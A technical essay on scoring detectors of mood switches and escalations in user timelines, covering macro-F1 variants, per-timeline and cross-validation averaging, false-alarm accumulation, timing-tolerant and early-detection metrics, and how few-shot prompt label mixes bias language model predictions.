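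With three labels, it is even harder to infer the individual F1 scores from macro-F1. A macro-F1 of *M* implies only that the F1 scores of the two event labels add up to at least 3*M* − 1, and the sum can hide a complete failure on one of them. Two of the models that Tsakalidis and colleagues tested on TalkLife illustrate this. One looks for shifts between the vectors that represent consecutive posts, and the other uses estimates of the emotion in each post.

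| TalkLife model | F1, switch | F1, escalation | F1, none | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts between posts | 0.009 | 0.440 | 0.913 | 0.454 |
| Emotion in each post | 0.065 | 0.318 | 0.909 | 0.431 |

The model with the higher macro-F1 found about 4 of the 885 switch posts, while the other found about 32. Both results are poor, but anyone who needed to detect sudden changes of mood would have chosen the wrong model by relying on macro-F1.

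### Two formulas with the same name

So far macro-F1 has meant the mean of the labels' F1 scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that researchers use the same name for a different calculation, in which they first average precision over the labels, then average recall over the labels, and finally take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst call the usual version "averaged F1" and the other "F1 of averages":

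$$\text{averaged F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k} \qquad\qquad \text{F1 of averages} = \frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

Here *P*<sub>*k*</sub> and *R*<sub>*k*</sub> are the precision and recall on label *k*, and a bar marks the mean over labels. Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is always at least as high as averaged F1. The gap is largest when one label has high precision and low recall while another has the reverse, and it can come arbitrarily close to 0.5. Imbalanced data make this pattern more likely. A cautious classifier has high precision and low recall on events, so its recall on ordinary posts must be higher than its precision on them.

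Suppose that 10 of 100 posts are events. One classifier flags a single post, which is an event. Another flags ten posts, of which four are events.

| Classifier | Events found | False alarms | Mean precision | Mean recall | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 of 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Bolder | 4 of 10 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Averaged F1 ranks the bolder classifier first by a wide margin, but F1 of averages ranks the cautious one first. The cautious classifier has perfect precision on events but a recall of only 0.1, so its harmonic mean for that label is low. F1 of averages takes the mean precision and mean recall across both labels before combining them, so the high precision on events offsets the lower precision on ordinary posts, and the perfect recall on ordinary posts offsets the low recall on events.

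Using F1 of averages instead of averaged F1 would have changed the published ranking on TalkLife. The per-label scores confirm that Tsakalidis and colleagues used averaged F1. Their second-best model, at 0.534, was a version of BERT, an older kind of language model, fine-tuned with a method suited to imbalanced data. A model built on the emotions that an emoji-prediction program detects in each post came fourth, at 0.504. F1 of averages, calculated from the published average precision and recall, would be 0.536 for BERT and 0.540 for the emoji-based model. The emoji-based model would then move up to second place, although it finds 12% of the switches and BERT finds 32%.

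F1 of averages can also give a misleadingly high score to a classifier that is wrong nearly all the time. Opitz and Burst's code includes an example with 100 items of one class and 10,100 of another. The classifier recognises all 100 but also assigns 10,000 of the others to the rare class. Averaged F1 is 0.02, and F1 of averages is 0.505. When they simulated a coin-flipping classifier on a 95-to-5 split, averaged F1 reached about 0.41 and F1 of averages about 0.56. A reader who doesn't know which formula was used therefore can't tell what score to expect from chance. The constant classifier, however, scores the same under both formulas if we count its undefined precision on events as zero.

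Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which version they use. But in Opitz's later survey, under a quarter of the 42 overview papers gave a formula for their measure. He quotes one team that trained and validated its system with averaged F1 and learned only afterwards that the contest organisers had ranked entries by F1 of averages.

### What macro-F1 needs beside it

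Any single number discards most of a confusion matrix, but macro-F1 discards less of what matters here than accuracy does. It showed which TalkLife models had learned nothing about events, whereas accuracy would have placed them within a point of the best. When all models are scored on the same test set, the event rate is the same for each, so differences in event rate between datasets can't distort the comparison. Macro-F1 can mislead readers when they see the average without the F1 of each class, or compare it with zero instead of with the score of a classifier that finds nothing.

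Both are easy to report. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on language models for protein sequences, contains a good example of the second. For every task, it plots the accuracy and macro-F1 of a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label in the training data, beside the scores of the real models. The paper describes this baseline as a lower bound for meaningful performance. That is slightly too strong for macro-F1, since the over-eager detector above scores below the bound and still carries information. But a score below the baseline needs an explanation, and if a model scores exactly at the baseline, someone should almost certainly check its confusion matrix.

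Tsakalidis and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for each of the three labels, along with two baselines. From that table, readers can see which of the models ignores switches, check which macro-F1 formula was used, and recompute the average over the event labels alone. Opitz also recommends reporting recall for each label when there are only a few, partly because recall is the metric that carries over to a dataset with different label frequencies.

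Binkhonain and Alfayaz, by contrast, print only macro-F1 and leave the other measures to an online appendix for lack of space. One of their tasks is to separate 187 security requirements from 323 others. On the full dataset, always answering "not security" would score 0.39, and always answering "security" would score 0.27. A small Llama model, given a few examples and told to act as an experienced analyst, scored between 0.13 and 0.17, which is worse than either constant answer and much worse than a coin flip. The model may have swapped the labels, or it may have replied with something that was not a label. These faults have different remedies, and readers cannot tell from the printed macro-F1 which one occurred.

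## From single posts to whole timelines

Most of the scores so far pool every post in a dataset, regardless of who wrote it. But moderators deal with people, and researchers can just as well compute F1 for each timeline and average the results. Researchers average over posts, labels, timelines or test splits, and the same predictions can get a different score each way.

### Pooling posts or averaging people

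The classifier from the first example found one of the woman's two events and raised three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33. Suppose the test set also contains a man who writes 100 posts, 20 of them events. The first classifier finds 18 of these and raises four false alarms, for an F1 of 0.86. A second classifier raises no false alarms and finds both of the woman's events, but only eight of the man's.

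| Classifier | F1, woman | F1, man | F1, posts pooled | F1, mean of the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The man wrote 20 of the 22 events, so his timeline largely determines the pooled score, while the mean gives both people equal weight. Pooling is more useful for estimating how many of a forum's events a detector will find, and averaging for estimating how well it will work for a typical user.

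The 2026 CLPsych contest uses both. Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026), in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, explain that the organisers score switch and escalation as two independent yes-or-no tasks. For the post-level score, the organisers pool the posts of all test users and compute one F1 for switches and one for escalations. For the timeline-level score, they compute each label's F1 within each timeline and then average over timelines. The final ranking, as Zhyrko and colleagues describe it, uses the mean of the two views. The best system that Ziaei Bideh and colleagues submitted shows how the numbers fit together:

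| | F1, switch | F1, escalation | Mean of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-level | 0.448 | 0.714 | 0.581 |
| Timeline-level | 0.416 | 0.709 | 0.563 |
| Combined | | | 0.572 |

Contestants call the numbers in the last column macro-F1, but the average leaves out the "no event" class, which the organisers included in 2022. Leaving it out would lower the best 2022 system's macro-F1 from 0.649 to 0.519 and the constant classifier's from 0.280 to zero, so scores from the two years would not be comparable even if the data were the same.

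The extra class, "none", also affected the order of the teams in 2022. A team called LAMA came third with a macro-F1 of 0.524, just ahead of the system in *Towards Capturing Changes in Mood and Identifying Suicidality Risk* (Boinepelli, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), which scored 0.519. Over switches and escalations alone, LAMA would have scored 0.351 and the other system 0.394. The other system found more events but also mislabelled many more ordinary posts, so its F1 on "none" was 0.10 lower than LAMA's.

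Post-level and timeline-level scores can rank real systems differently, as well as invented ones. Buyanov and colleagues list six attempts at the 2026 task. Their sixth scored far higher than their first at post level (0.498 against 0.371) but slightly lower at timeline level (0.360 against 0.372). Even the contest's winner, at 0.561, was marginally behind Ziaei Bideh and colleagues at timeline level. With only ten test users, though, differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

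### Timelines without an event

When F1 is averaged over timelines, it can be undefined for some of them, a problem that pooling almost always avoids. If a timeline contains no event and the detector flags nothing, there are no true positives, false positives or false negatives, so F1 is 0/0. The detector was right, but whoever writes the evaluation code has to choose a score for that timeline.

Suppose 15 of 100 timelines contain an event, which is about the most that Change My View can have if 2.9% of its replies are events. The table compares four detectors under three conventions. The "useful" detector has an average F1 of 0.6 on the 15 timelines with events and raises a false alarm in 25 of the other 85. The "noisy" detector makes no errors on the 15 but raises a false alarm in all 85 of the others.

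| Detector | 0/0 counts as 0 | 0/0 counts as 1 | Event-free timelines left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Silent | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Noisy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

If 0/0 counts as 0, a perfect detector scores 0.15, which a reader who doesn't know the convention would take for a failure. False alarms in event-free timelines also don't lower the score, because such a timeline scores 0 whether or not the detector flags anything. If 0/0 counts as 1, a detector that flags nothing gets full marks on every event-free timeline and scores well above the useful one. Leaving out event-free timelines gives the first three detectors sensible scores but makes the noisy one look perfect. No single average covers both kinds of timeline well, but reporting the mean F1 over timelines with events alongside the share of event-free timelines that get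 a false alarm would distinguish all four detectors.

Neither Buyanov and colleagues nor Zhyrko and colleagues specify which convention the 2026 contest used. With ten test timelines, changing one timeline's F1 for a label from 0 to 1 raises that label's average by 0.1 and the combined score by 0.025, which is more than the 0.016 between second and fifth place.

Undefined precision causes a similar inconsistency. In their TalkLife paper, Tsakalidis and colleagues evidently counted the constant classifier's undefined precision on the two event labels as zero, since they report its average precision as 0.282, a third of its precision on "none". In the overview of the 2022 contest, Tsakalidis and colleagues left the average blank.

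### Averaging over folds

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into equal parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Tsakalidis and colleagues divided their 500 TalkLife timelines into five folds of 100. Each fold produces its own confusion matrix, so researchers must again decide whether to score each fold and average the scores, or pool the counts and compute one score.

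*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) compares three ways to compute F1 across folds: averaging the F1 of each fold, averaging precision and recall separately and taking their harmonic mean, and adding up the counts from all folds and computing F1 once. The experiments showed that only the third method avoids bias, and that the bias of the other two is worst when the classes are highly imbalanced.

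A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose each fold has two events, and a classifier finds each event with probability one half and never raises a false alarm. It finds neither event in a quarter of folds (F1 of 0), one in half of them (0.67), and both in a quarter (1), so the mean F1 is 0.58. Pooled over many folds, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The mean is lower because missing one event lowers a fold's F1 by 0.33, and missing the second lowers it by another 0.67. Computing F1 from mean precision and mean recall gives 0.60 if folds without alarms count as having zero precision, and 0.67 if the researcher leaves them out of the mean precision.

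The same arithmetic applies to timelines. The 2026 test set seems to have 21 switches among ten users, or about two each. With so few, this classifier would have an expected post-level F1 near 0.67 and a timeline-level F1 near 0.58, even if it worked equally well for everyone. A lower timeline-level score is therefore weak evidence that a detector fails some users. The precision and recall that Zhyrko and colleagues report for their prompted Llama model imply a post-level macro-F1 of 0.49. Together with their combined score of 0.442, that implies a timeline-level macro-F1 of about 0.39. Some of that gap probably comes from each person having so few events.

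Averaging F1 over timelines is still more useful than averaging it over folds. Each timeline belongs to one person, so the average measures how well the classifier performs per user, although it may differ from the pooled score. The division into folds is arbitrary, so the average F1 of a fold is not useful in itself.

### How false alarms add up

A false-positive rate that looks low per post can still mean that most users get a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags each ordinary post with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in an event-free timeline of *n* posts is

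$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

The middle column of the table uses a post-level false-positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the rate that would keep false alarms to 5% of event-free timelines.

| Posts in timeline | Timelines with a false alarm, at 1% per post | Rate per post needed for 5% of timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.51% |
| 37 | 31% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.05% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.02% |

The best TalkLife classifier wrongly flagged 2% of posts as switches. TalkLife timelines average about 37 posts, and at that error rate about half of all 37-post timelines without a switch would get at least one false alarm. A person who posts daily writes 300 posts in ten months, so a false alarm would be more likely in their timeline.

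When users are the unit, precision falls as timelines get longer, even if the detector and the share of users with an event stay the same. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 users have an event and that the detector flags 40 of those 50. With 37 posts per user and a 1% false-positive rate per post, it would also flag about 295 of the 950 users without an event, so 12% of the flagged users would have one. With 300 posts per user, it would wrongly flag about 903, and the share would fall to 4%.

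#### Errors that cluster within a user

In practice, errors are not independent, because whatever misleads a classifier about one post often recurs in the same person's next post. Tsakalidis and colleagues show part of a TalkLife timeline in which their best classifier labelled three cheerful greetings to other users as switches. It missed both posts of the actual switch, in which the person complained about school and a sore leg. They explain that most TalkLife users write in a negative mood, so the classifier had learned to treat a positive tone as the deviation. It will tend to repeat this mistake on a habitually cheerful user's posts.

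Clustering leaves the number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them on fewer people. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 8% of posts by one user in ten and 0.22% of posts by everyone else. The average is still 1%, but the share of event-free timelines with a false alarm falls from 31% to 17% for 37-post timelines and from 95% to 54% for 300-post timelines. In general, when false-positive rates differ between users, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates the share of people with at least one false alarm. Wrongly flagged users also receive more false alarms each, averaging 2.2 in the 37-post timelines, up from 1.2.

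A moderator therefore cannot work out from the post-level false-positive rate how many people a detector will wrongly flag. This requires counting the event-free timelines that have at least one false alarm, and the count applies only to timelines of similar length.

#### Waiting for a second alarm

One remedy is to contact a person only after two alarms in the same calendar week. If someone posts once a day and the classifier has a 1% false-positive rate with independent errors, 30% of five-week timelines will contain at least one false alarm, but only 1% will contain two in the same week. Over 43 weeks, those shares rise to 95% and 8%.

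The two-alarm rule is more likely to miss short events than long ones. If the detector flags each event post with probability 0.8, it flags 80% of events that consist of a single post. Under the two-alarm rule, such an event also needs a false alarm in the same week, so only about 5% of single-post events would trigger contact. If an event has two posts in one week, both would raise an alarm 64% of the time, and if it has three, at least two would do so 90% of the time. The rule also delays contact until the second alarm. It suits escalations better than sudden switches, and the best TalkLife classifier was better at detecting long escalations than short ones.

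The rule helps less when errors cluster in certain users, because those users are more likely to produce the repeated errors that trigger it. With the same split in error rates between one user in ten and everyone else, the rule would cut false alarms over five weeks from 16% of timelines to about 4%, four times the figure for independent errors. Nearly all the timelines in that 4% would belong to users with the higher error rate, more than two fifths of whom would still trigger a false contact within five weeks.

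### Credit for near misses

Post-level scoring counts an alarm that comes one post late as two errors, a miss at the right post and a false alarm at the next. This is too harsh for many uses, since a moderator who opens the timeline will see both posts. The right post may also not be well defined. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, contrast a chatbot user who refers to depressive thoughts in one session with a user whose references form a trend over time. In the second case, a detector could correctly identify the trend but place its start at a different post than the annotators did.

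Tsakalidis and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of predictions for the same timeline. One has the right pattern of switches and escalations, shifted slightly in time. The other tracks the person's mood less accurately, yet its post-level scores on both event labels are equal or better. To deal with such cases, they adapted two kinds of score from other fields and used both again in the 2022 contest, but the 2026 ranking uses neither.

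#### Window-based scores

The window-based scores come from research on detecting change points. A prediction of label *l* counts as correct if it falls within *w* posts of a post that really has that label, and each prediction can count only once. With TP<sub>*w*</sub> for the number of correct predictions under this rule,

$$P_w = \frac{TP_w}{\text{posts predicted as } l} \qquad\qquad R_w = \frac{TP_w}{\text{posts that are } l}$$

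The researchers compute both for every timeline and label, then average over timelines. If the classifier had raised its last alarm for the woman with forty posts at post 32 instead of post 36, it would have been one post late for the event at post 31. The post-level precision and recall for her timeline would still be 0.25 and 0.50, but with *w* = 1 they would be 0.50 and 1.

A wider window also makes a random alarm more likely to count as correct. In a 37-post timeline with one single-post event in the middle, a random alarm hits the event 3% of the time. With *w* = 3, it counts as correct 19% of the time, because seven posts are close enough. A window-based score should therefore be compared with a random baseline computed with the same window.

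#### Coverage scores

The coverage scores come from image segmentation, where a program outlines objects in a picture. They compare regions, meaning unbroken runs of posts with the same label. The overlap between a true region and a predicted one is the number of posts in both divided by the number in either. Coverage recall takes the best overlap for each true region and averages these, weighting longer regions more. Coverage precision does the same for each predicted region:

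$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{T} |T| \max_{M} O(T,M)}{\sum_{T} |T|} \qquad\qquad C_p = \frac{\sum_{M} |M| \max_{T} O(T,M)}{\sum_{M} |M|}$$

where *T* runs over true regions, *M* over predicted regions, and *O* is the overlap.

Suppose an escalation covers posts 10 to 14. One detector flags posts 10, 12 and 14, and another flags every post from 12 to 17. The first has a post-level F1 of 0.75 and the second 0.55. But the first splits one escalation into three regions, each overlapping the true region by only a fifth, so its coverage precision and recall are both 0.20, while the second detector's are both 0.375. Coverage can be stricter than post-level scoring, and it gives no credit for a single-post alarm that is one post away from a single-post switch.

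On TalkLife, the version of BERT trained for imbalanced data and the model that looks for shifts between consecutive posts have nearly equal F1 on escalations, so comparing them shows what coverage adds.

| TalkLife model, escalations only | F1 | Coverage precision | Coverage recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.436 | 0.160 | 0.423 |
| Shifts between posts | 0.440 | 0.344 | 0.180 |

BERT judges each post in isolation, and Tsakalidis and colleagues observe that such models tend to predict more regions than necessary. Someone who wants to show a clinician a readable summary of a user's escalations might prefer the other model, even though it misses more escalations.

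The 2022 results contain a reversal between the two kinds of score. Boinepelli and colleagues compare their system with the organisers' baseline, a simple model based on word frequencies. The table gives averages over the three labels:

| Score | Baseline | Boinepelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Post-level F1 | 0.492 | 0.520 |
| Window-based precision / recall | 0.496 / 0.539 | 0.530 / 0.646 |
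| Coverage precision / recall | 0.377 / 0.424 | 0.346 / 0.405 |

Their system beats the baseline on post-level F1 and both window-based scores but does worse on coverage. Based on the per-label results in the contest overview, the "none" class appears to be the reason. Their coverage recall on "none" was 0.486, compared with 0.762 for the baseline, because every false alarm splits a long quiet stretch in two. On switches, their coverage recall was 0.356 and the baseline's was 0.008. Averaged over switches and escalations only, their system leads on both coverage precision (0.25 to 0.20) and coverage recall (0.36 to 0.26).

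#### When leniency goes too far

Research on anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings from a water plant, shows how generous scoring can make a comparison misleading. Anomalies often last for hundreds of readings, and an operator needs only one alarm to investigate. Many papers therefore used "point adjustment", which counts every reading in an anomaly as found if the detector flags any of them. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that with this adjustment, random anomaly scores could match or beat published methods.

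Suppose that 5% of readings are anomalous, in stretches of 100, and that a program flags 2% of readings at random. Without adjustment, its precision is 0.05, its recall 0.02 and its F1 0.03. But the chance of at least one flag in a stretch of 100 is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%, so recall after adjustment is 0.87. Each false alarm still counts once, while an anomalous stretch with at least one flag counts as 100 true positives, so precision rises to 0.70 and F1 to 0.77.

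Events in user timelines are usually much shorter, so the adjustment inflates scores less, but it still inflates them. If 15% of posts belong to events and each event lasts three posts, a program that flags 15% of posts at random has an F1 of 0.15 before adjustment and 0.35 after it. The window-based and coverage scores largely avoid this inflation. In window-based scoring, one alarm can count as at most one true positive, and in coverage scoring, one alarm inside a 100-post region has an overlap of only 0.01. Kim and colleagues propose a stricter adjustment that applies only if the detector has flagged more than a chosen percentage of an event's posts.

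### Penalties for late detection

A timing error matters more if the alarm comes weeks late. The best-known scores that penalise delay come from eRisk, a series of contests on detecting risks such as depression and self-harm from people's online writing. A system receives each user's posts in order and may raise an alarm at any time, but cannot withdraw it. The label applies to the whole user, so the contest rewards systems that identify positive users from as few posts as possible.

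Losada and Crestani (2016), in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, introduced the first of these scores, the early risk detection error, or ERDE. Each user contributes a cost, and the score is the average cost, so lower is better:

$$\text{ERDE}_o = \begin{cases} c_{fp} & \text{for a false alarm} \\ 1 & \text{for a missed positive user} \\ 1 - \dfrac{1}{1+e^{\,k-o}} & \text{for a correct alarm after } k \text{ posts} \\ 0 & \text{for correct silence} \end{cases}$$

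The penalty for a false alarm, *c*<sub>*fp*</sub>, is usually set to the share of users who are positive. The parameter *o* is the number of posts at which the penalty for delay reaches one half, and eRisk has mostly used 5 and 50. With *o* = 5, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.02 after one post, 0.50 after five and 0.99 after ten.

ERDE's main weakness is that its delay penalty works almost like a deadline. With *o* = 50, a correct alarm after 40 posts receives almost no penalty, while one after 60 posts is penalized almost as heavily as missing the user entirely. A wrong alarm still receives the full penalty *c*<sub>*fp*</sub>, however late it is. If 10% of users are positive, a system that has read 55 posts should therefore raise an alarm only if it is at least 94% sure, and after 60 posts only if it is more than 99.9% sure. The best strategy under ERDE is to stop raising alarms just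 after the deadline, although a moderator would still want to know about these users.

ERDE also makes poor systems look good when positive users are rare. If 10% of users are positive, a system that never raises an alarm scores 0.10, and one that flags everyone after the first post scores about 0.09 with *o* = 5. Both scores look like low error rates, although neither system distinguishes positive users from the rest.

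Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018), in *Measuring the Latency of Depression Detection in Social Media*, proposed a score with a gentler penalty, and eRisk later adopted it alongside ERDE. It multiplies the ordinary user-level F1 by a speed factor:

$$F_{\text{latency}} = F_1 \times \left(1 - \underset{\text{true positives}}{\text{median}}\ \text{penalty}(k)\right) \qquad \text{penalty}(k) = -1 + \frac{2}{1+e^{-p(k-1)}}$$

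An alarm raised after reading only the first post incurs no penalty. With eRisk's usual value of 0.0078 for *p*, the penalty is 0.04 after 10 posts, 0.19 after 50 and 0.50 after 142. A system with an F1 of 0.60 and a median delay of 50 posts would score 0.49. The score is zero, as it should be, for a system that never raises an alarm.

The median doesn't reflect how slow the slowest detections are. Suppose a system finds all 100 positive users without a false alarm, 51 of them after one post and 49 after a thousand. The median penalty is zero, so the system gets a perfect score of 1.00, the same as a system that finds all 100 after one post. Reporting the whole distribution of delays, or at least a high percentile, would show the difference.

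Neither score transfers directly to moments of change, because both count posts from the start of a user's history. That makes sense when the label describes the person throughout. For events within a timeline, the count has to start at the event. Suppose a switch occurs at post 300 and a detector flags it at that post. The detection has no delay, but a latency-weighted F1 based on such detections would be only 0.18 times the ordinary F1. Researchers could instead use the ranges that the TalkLife annotators marked to measure the delay from the event's first post, in posts or hours.

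## How examples in the prompt shift predictions towards or away from the rare class

Examples in a prompt give the model information about the task, such as how abrupt a change of mood must be to count as a switch. Their mix of labels may also influence how often the model predicts each label. Examples also lengthen the prompt, and in a timeline task, long ones leave less room for the person's own earlier posts. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of prompts for detecting illicit promotion, warns that too many examples can add noise, raise the cost and exceed the amount of text a model can use effectively.

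If a score rises between one shot and three, as it might in a comparison like Ali and colleagues', any of these changes could be the cause. Researchers can rule out one of them, a shift in the label mix, by keeping that mix constant. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that answer questions about pictures, balancing the labels wherever possible at every shot count from 1 to 32. With 16 examples, the largest model gained 27.2 percentage points over zero-shot on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a three-legged peacock, and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. An uneven label mix in the prompt is unlikely to explain the larger gain. Most few-shot experiments on rare events lack this control.

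### The chance that a prompt contains no event

The simplest way to choose examples is to draw posts at random from the labelled data. If a share π of posts are events, the chance that none of *n* examples is an event is (1 − π)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Examples | No event, at a 3% event rate | No switch, at TalkLife's rate of 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% |
| 3 | 91% | 86% |
| 8 | 78% | 68% |
| 9 | 76% | 65% |
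| 32 | 38% | 21% |

At a 3% event rate, a prompt needs 99 randomly chosen examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one event. With 32 examples, 38% of prompts contain no event, 37% contain one and 25% contain two or more. Two teams could therefore both report a "32-shot" result when only one of their prompts included an event.

Balanced selection avoids this by making half the examples events, but then events are about 17 times as common in the prompt as in the data. The balance is harder to describe when each example is a whole labelled timeline, because one example contains many labels. Half of the four posts in Ali and colleagues' one-shot TalkLife template are events. A random TalkLife timeline would have about 37 labels, of which nearly six would be events on average. Three random timelines from Change My View would contain about 15 labelled replies, but at an event rate of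 2.9% the chance of seeing no event would be at least 61%.

### Correcting for the prompt's label mix

Suppose a model treats the share of events among its examples as the event rate. The prompt's odds of an event are then its prior odds, the odds it starts from before reading a new post. If the true event rate is different, anyone who knows it can correct the model's odds in the same way as the precision from an enriched test set:

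$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\text{true prior odds}}{\text{prompt's prior odds}}$$

Suppose a model that has read balanced examples gives a post a probability of 0.9 of being an event. The model's odds are 9, and the prompt's prior odds are 1. At a true event rate of 3%, the prior odds are 3/97, or 0.031, so the corrected odds are 0.28 and the corrected probability is about 0.22. The post is probably not an event. The corrected probability reaches one half only when the model's own probability is 0.97, so a program that takes the more probable label, raising an alarm at 0.5, would produce far too many false alarms.

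The correction matters less when events are common. Two of the five examples in Zhyrko and colleagues' prompt contain a switch, so the prompt's prior odds of a switch are 2 to 3. The correction would lower a predicted probability of 0.9 to 0.40 at TalkLife's switch rate of 4.7%, but only to 0.79 at a rate of 22%, which is roughly what the 2026 contest data may have.

The formula multiplies every post's odds by the same number, so it never changes which of two posts the model rates as more likely to be an event. It has the same effect as moving the alarm threshold, so it can correct the number of alarms but cannot make the model better at telling events from ordinary posts. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

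### How closely models follow the label mix

The formula assumes that the model uses the prompt's label mix as its prior. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3's predictions at least shifted towards that mix. The researchers gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version four labelled film reviews and had it classify others, half of which were positive. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model predicted it far too often, a tendency they called majority-label bias. This bias also explained why one example sometimes gave worse results than none. On a dataset with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the example's label.

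The bias has weakened in some later models. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, repeats the four-example sentiment test and finds a weaker link between the majority label and the predictions in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) still finds the bias in three commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when they diagnose skin lesions and collapsed lungs from images. With the number of examples fixed, the share of images the models classified as positive rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

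The models also learned separate rates for different groups of patients. When positive examples were more common for one skin tone than another, the models' rates of positive predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30 percentage points. A text classifier might make the same mistake if every event in its prompt came from a teenager's timeline.

These experiments show the direction of the effect but don't test whether its size matches the formula. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the size in a setting where the right answer is known. They listed flips of a biased coin in the prompt and compared each model's probability of heads on the next flip with the correct one. All the models started biased towards heads. Three flips brought them much closer to the correct probability, but even 100 did not fully convey the coin's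 bias. When the coin's bias changed halfway through a sequence, the models updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, except that they gave older flips less weight.

Stating the rate in words worked less well. When the prompt said that a coin lands on heads a given percentage of the time, models without instruction training put the probability of heads at around 60% to 80%, whatever the percentage. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%. A sentence in the prompt saying that 3% of posts are events may therefore have less effect than the examples beside it, although the coin result may not carry over to posts, which contain text the model has to interpret.

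Newer models also combine examples with prior expectations. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), models had to predict numbers when the variable names suggested one relation and the examples showed another. GPT-5.2 initially gave the suggested relation a probability of 0.81, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 0.90. With the names hidden, each contradicting example multiplied the odds of the other relation by 1.58 for GPT-5.2 and 1.35 for Claude. At those rates, it would take four contradicting examples to make the other relation more probable for GPT-5.2 and eight for Claude. Label names such as "switch" and "escalation" presumably carry expectations too, so a model's prior after a few examples is likely to fall between its initial prior and the one the examples suggest.

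Each additional example may also add less evidence than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence from *N* examples as growing more slowly than *N*, so 32 examples would provide less than four times as much evidence as eight.

The effect of a single example on the predictions depends heavily on the model. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The three labels were equally common in the data. The table shows the smallest share of predictions that would have to change for the predicted label frequencies to match the true ones. A model that always gave the same label would score 0.67.

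| Model | No example | One "entailment" example | One "neutral" example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

One neutral example made the smaller Llama model give almost everything the same label. For the larger Llama model, an entailment example almost removed the imbalance, while a neutral example doubled it. The example's label had no statistically significant effect on the performance of Mistral 7B. Applying the prior-correction formula by counting the labels in the prompt would therefore be about right for some models and badly wrong for others.

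### Order and calibration

The order of the examples also affects predictions, not only the number with each label. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to predict labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, which they called recency bias. Given three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although only half were. It must therefore have mislabelled close to 80% of the positive ones. In another prompt with two examples, swapping their order reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

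Other models instead shift their predictions away from recently shown labels. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) report this in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* for two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also found that an example shifted a model's predictions more when the model had given its label a low probability beforehand. An example of a rare event that looks like an ordinary post may therefore shift predictions more than an obvious one.

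When the examples are whole timelines, researchers have less freedom to reorder the posts, which have to stay chronological. Ali and colleagues' four-post template ends with a switch and an escalation. This order would make a model with recency bias more likely to report events, and a model with the opposite bias less likely to.

Since the prompt's effect on a model is hard to predict, Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring it. Their method, contextual calibration, replaces the text to be classified with text that has no content, such as "N/A". With one prompt that contained a positive and a negative example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A", then picks the label with the highest result. With that prompt, it would label a review positive only if GPT-3 gave the positive label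 a probability above 61.8%. Across their tasks, calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

For two labels, contextual calibration is the prior-correction formula with a measured prior instead of a counted one, and with the true prior odds set to 1. It is designed to give both labels equal scores when the text is uninformative, which is wrong when events are rare. Suppose the examples in a prompt are mostly ordinary posts, and the model gives "N/A" a 5% probability of being an event and a new post 20%. Contextual calibration raises the new post's probability to 83%, which triggers an alarm. Multiplying the resulting odds by the true prior odds at a 3% event rate lowers the probability to 13%. Without this second step, calibration could cause a detector that previously found no events to raise far too many alarms.

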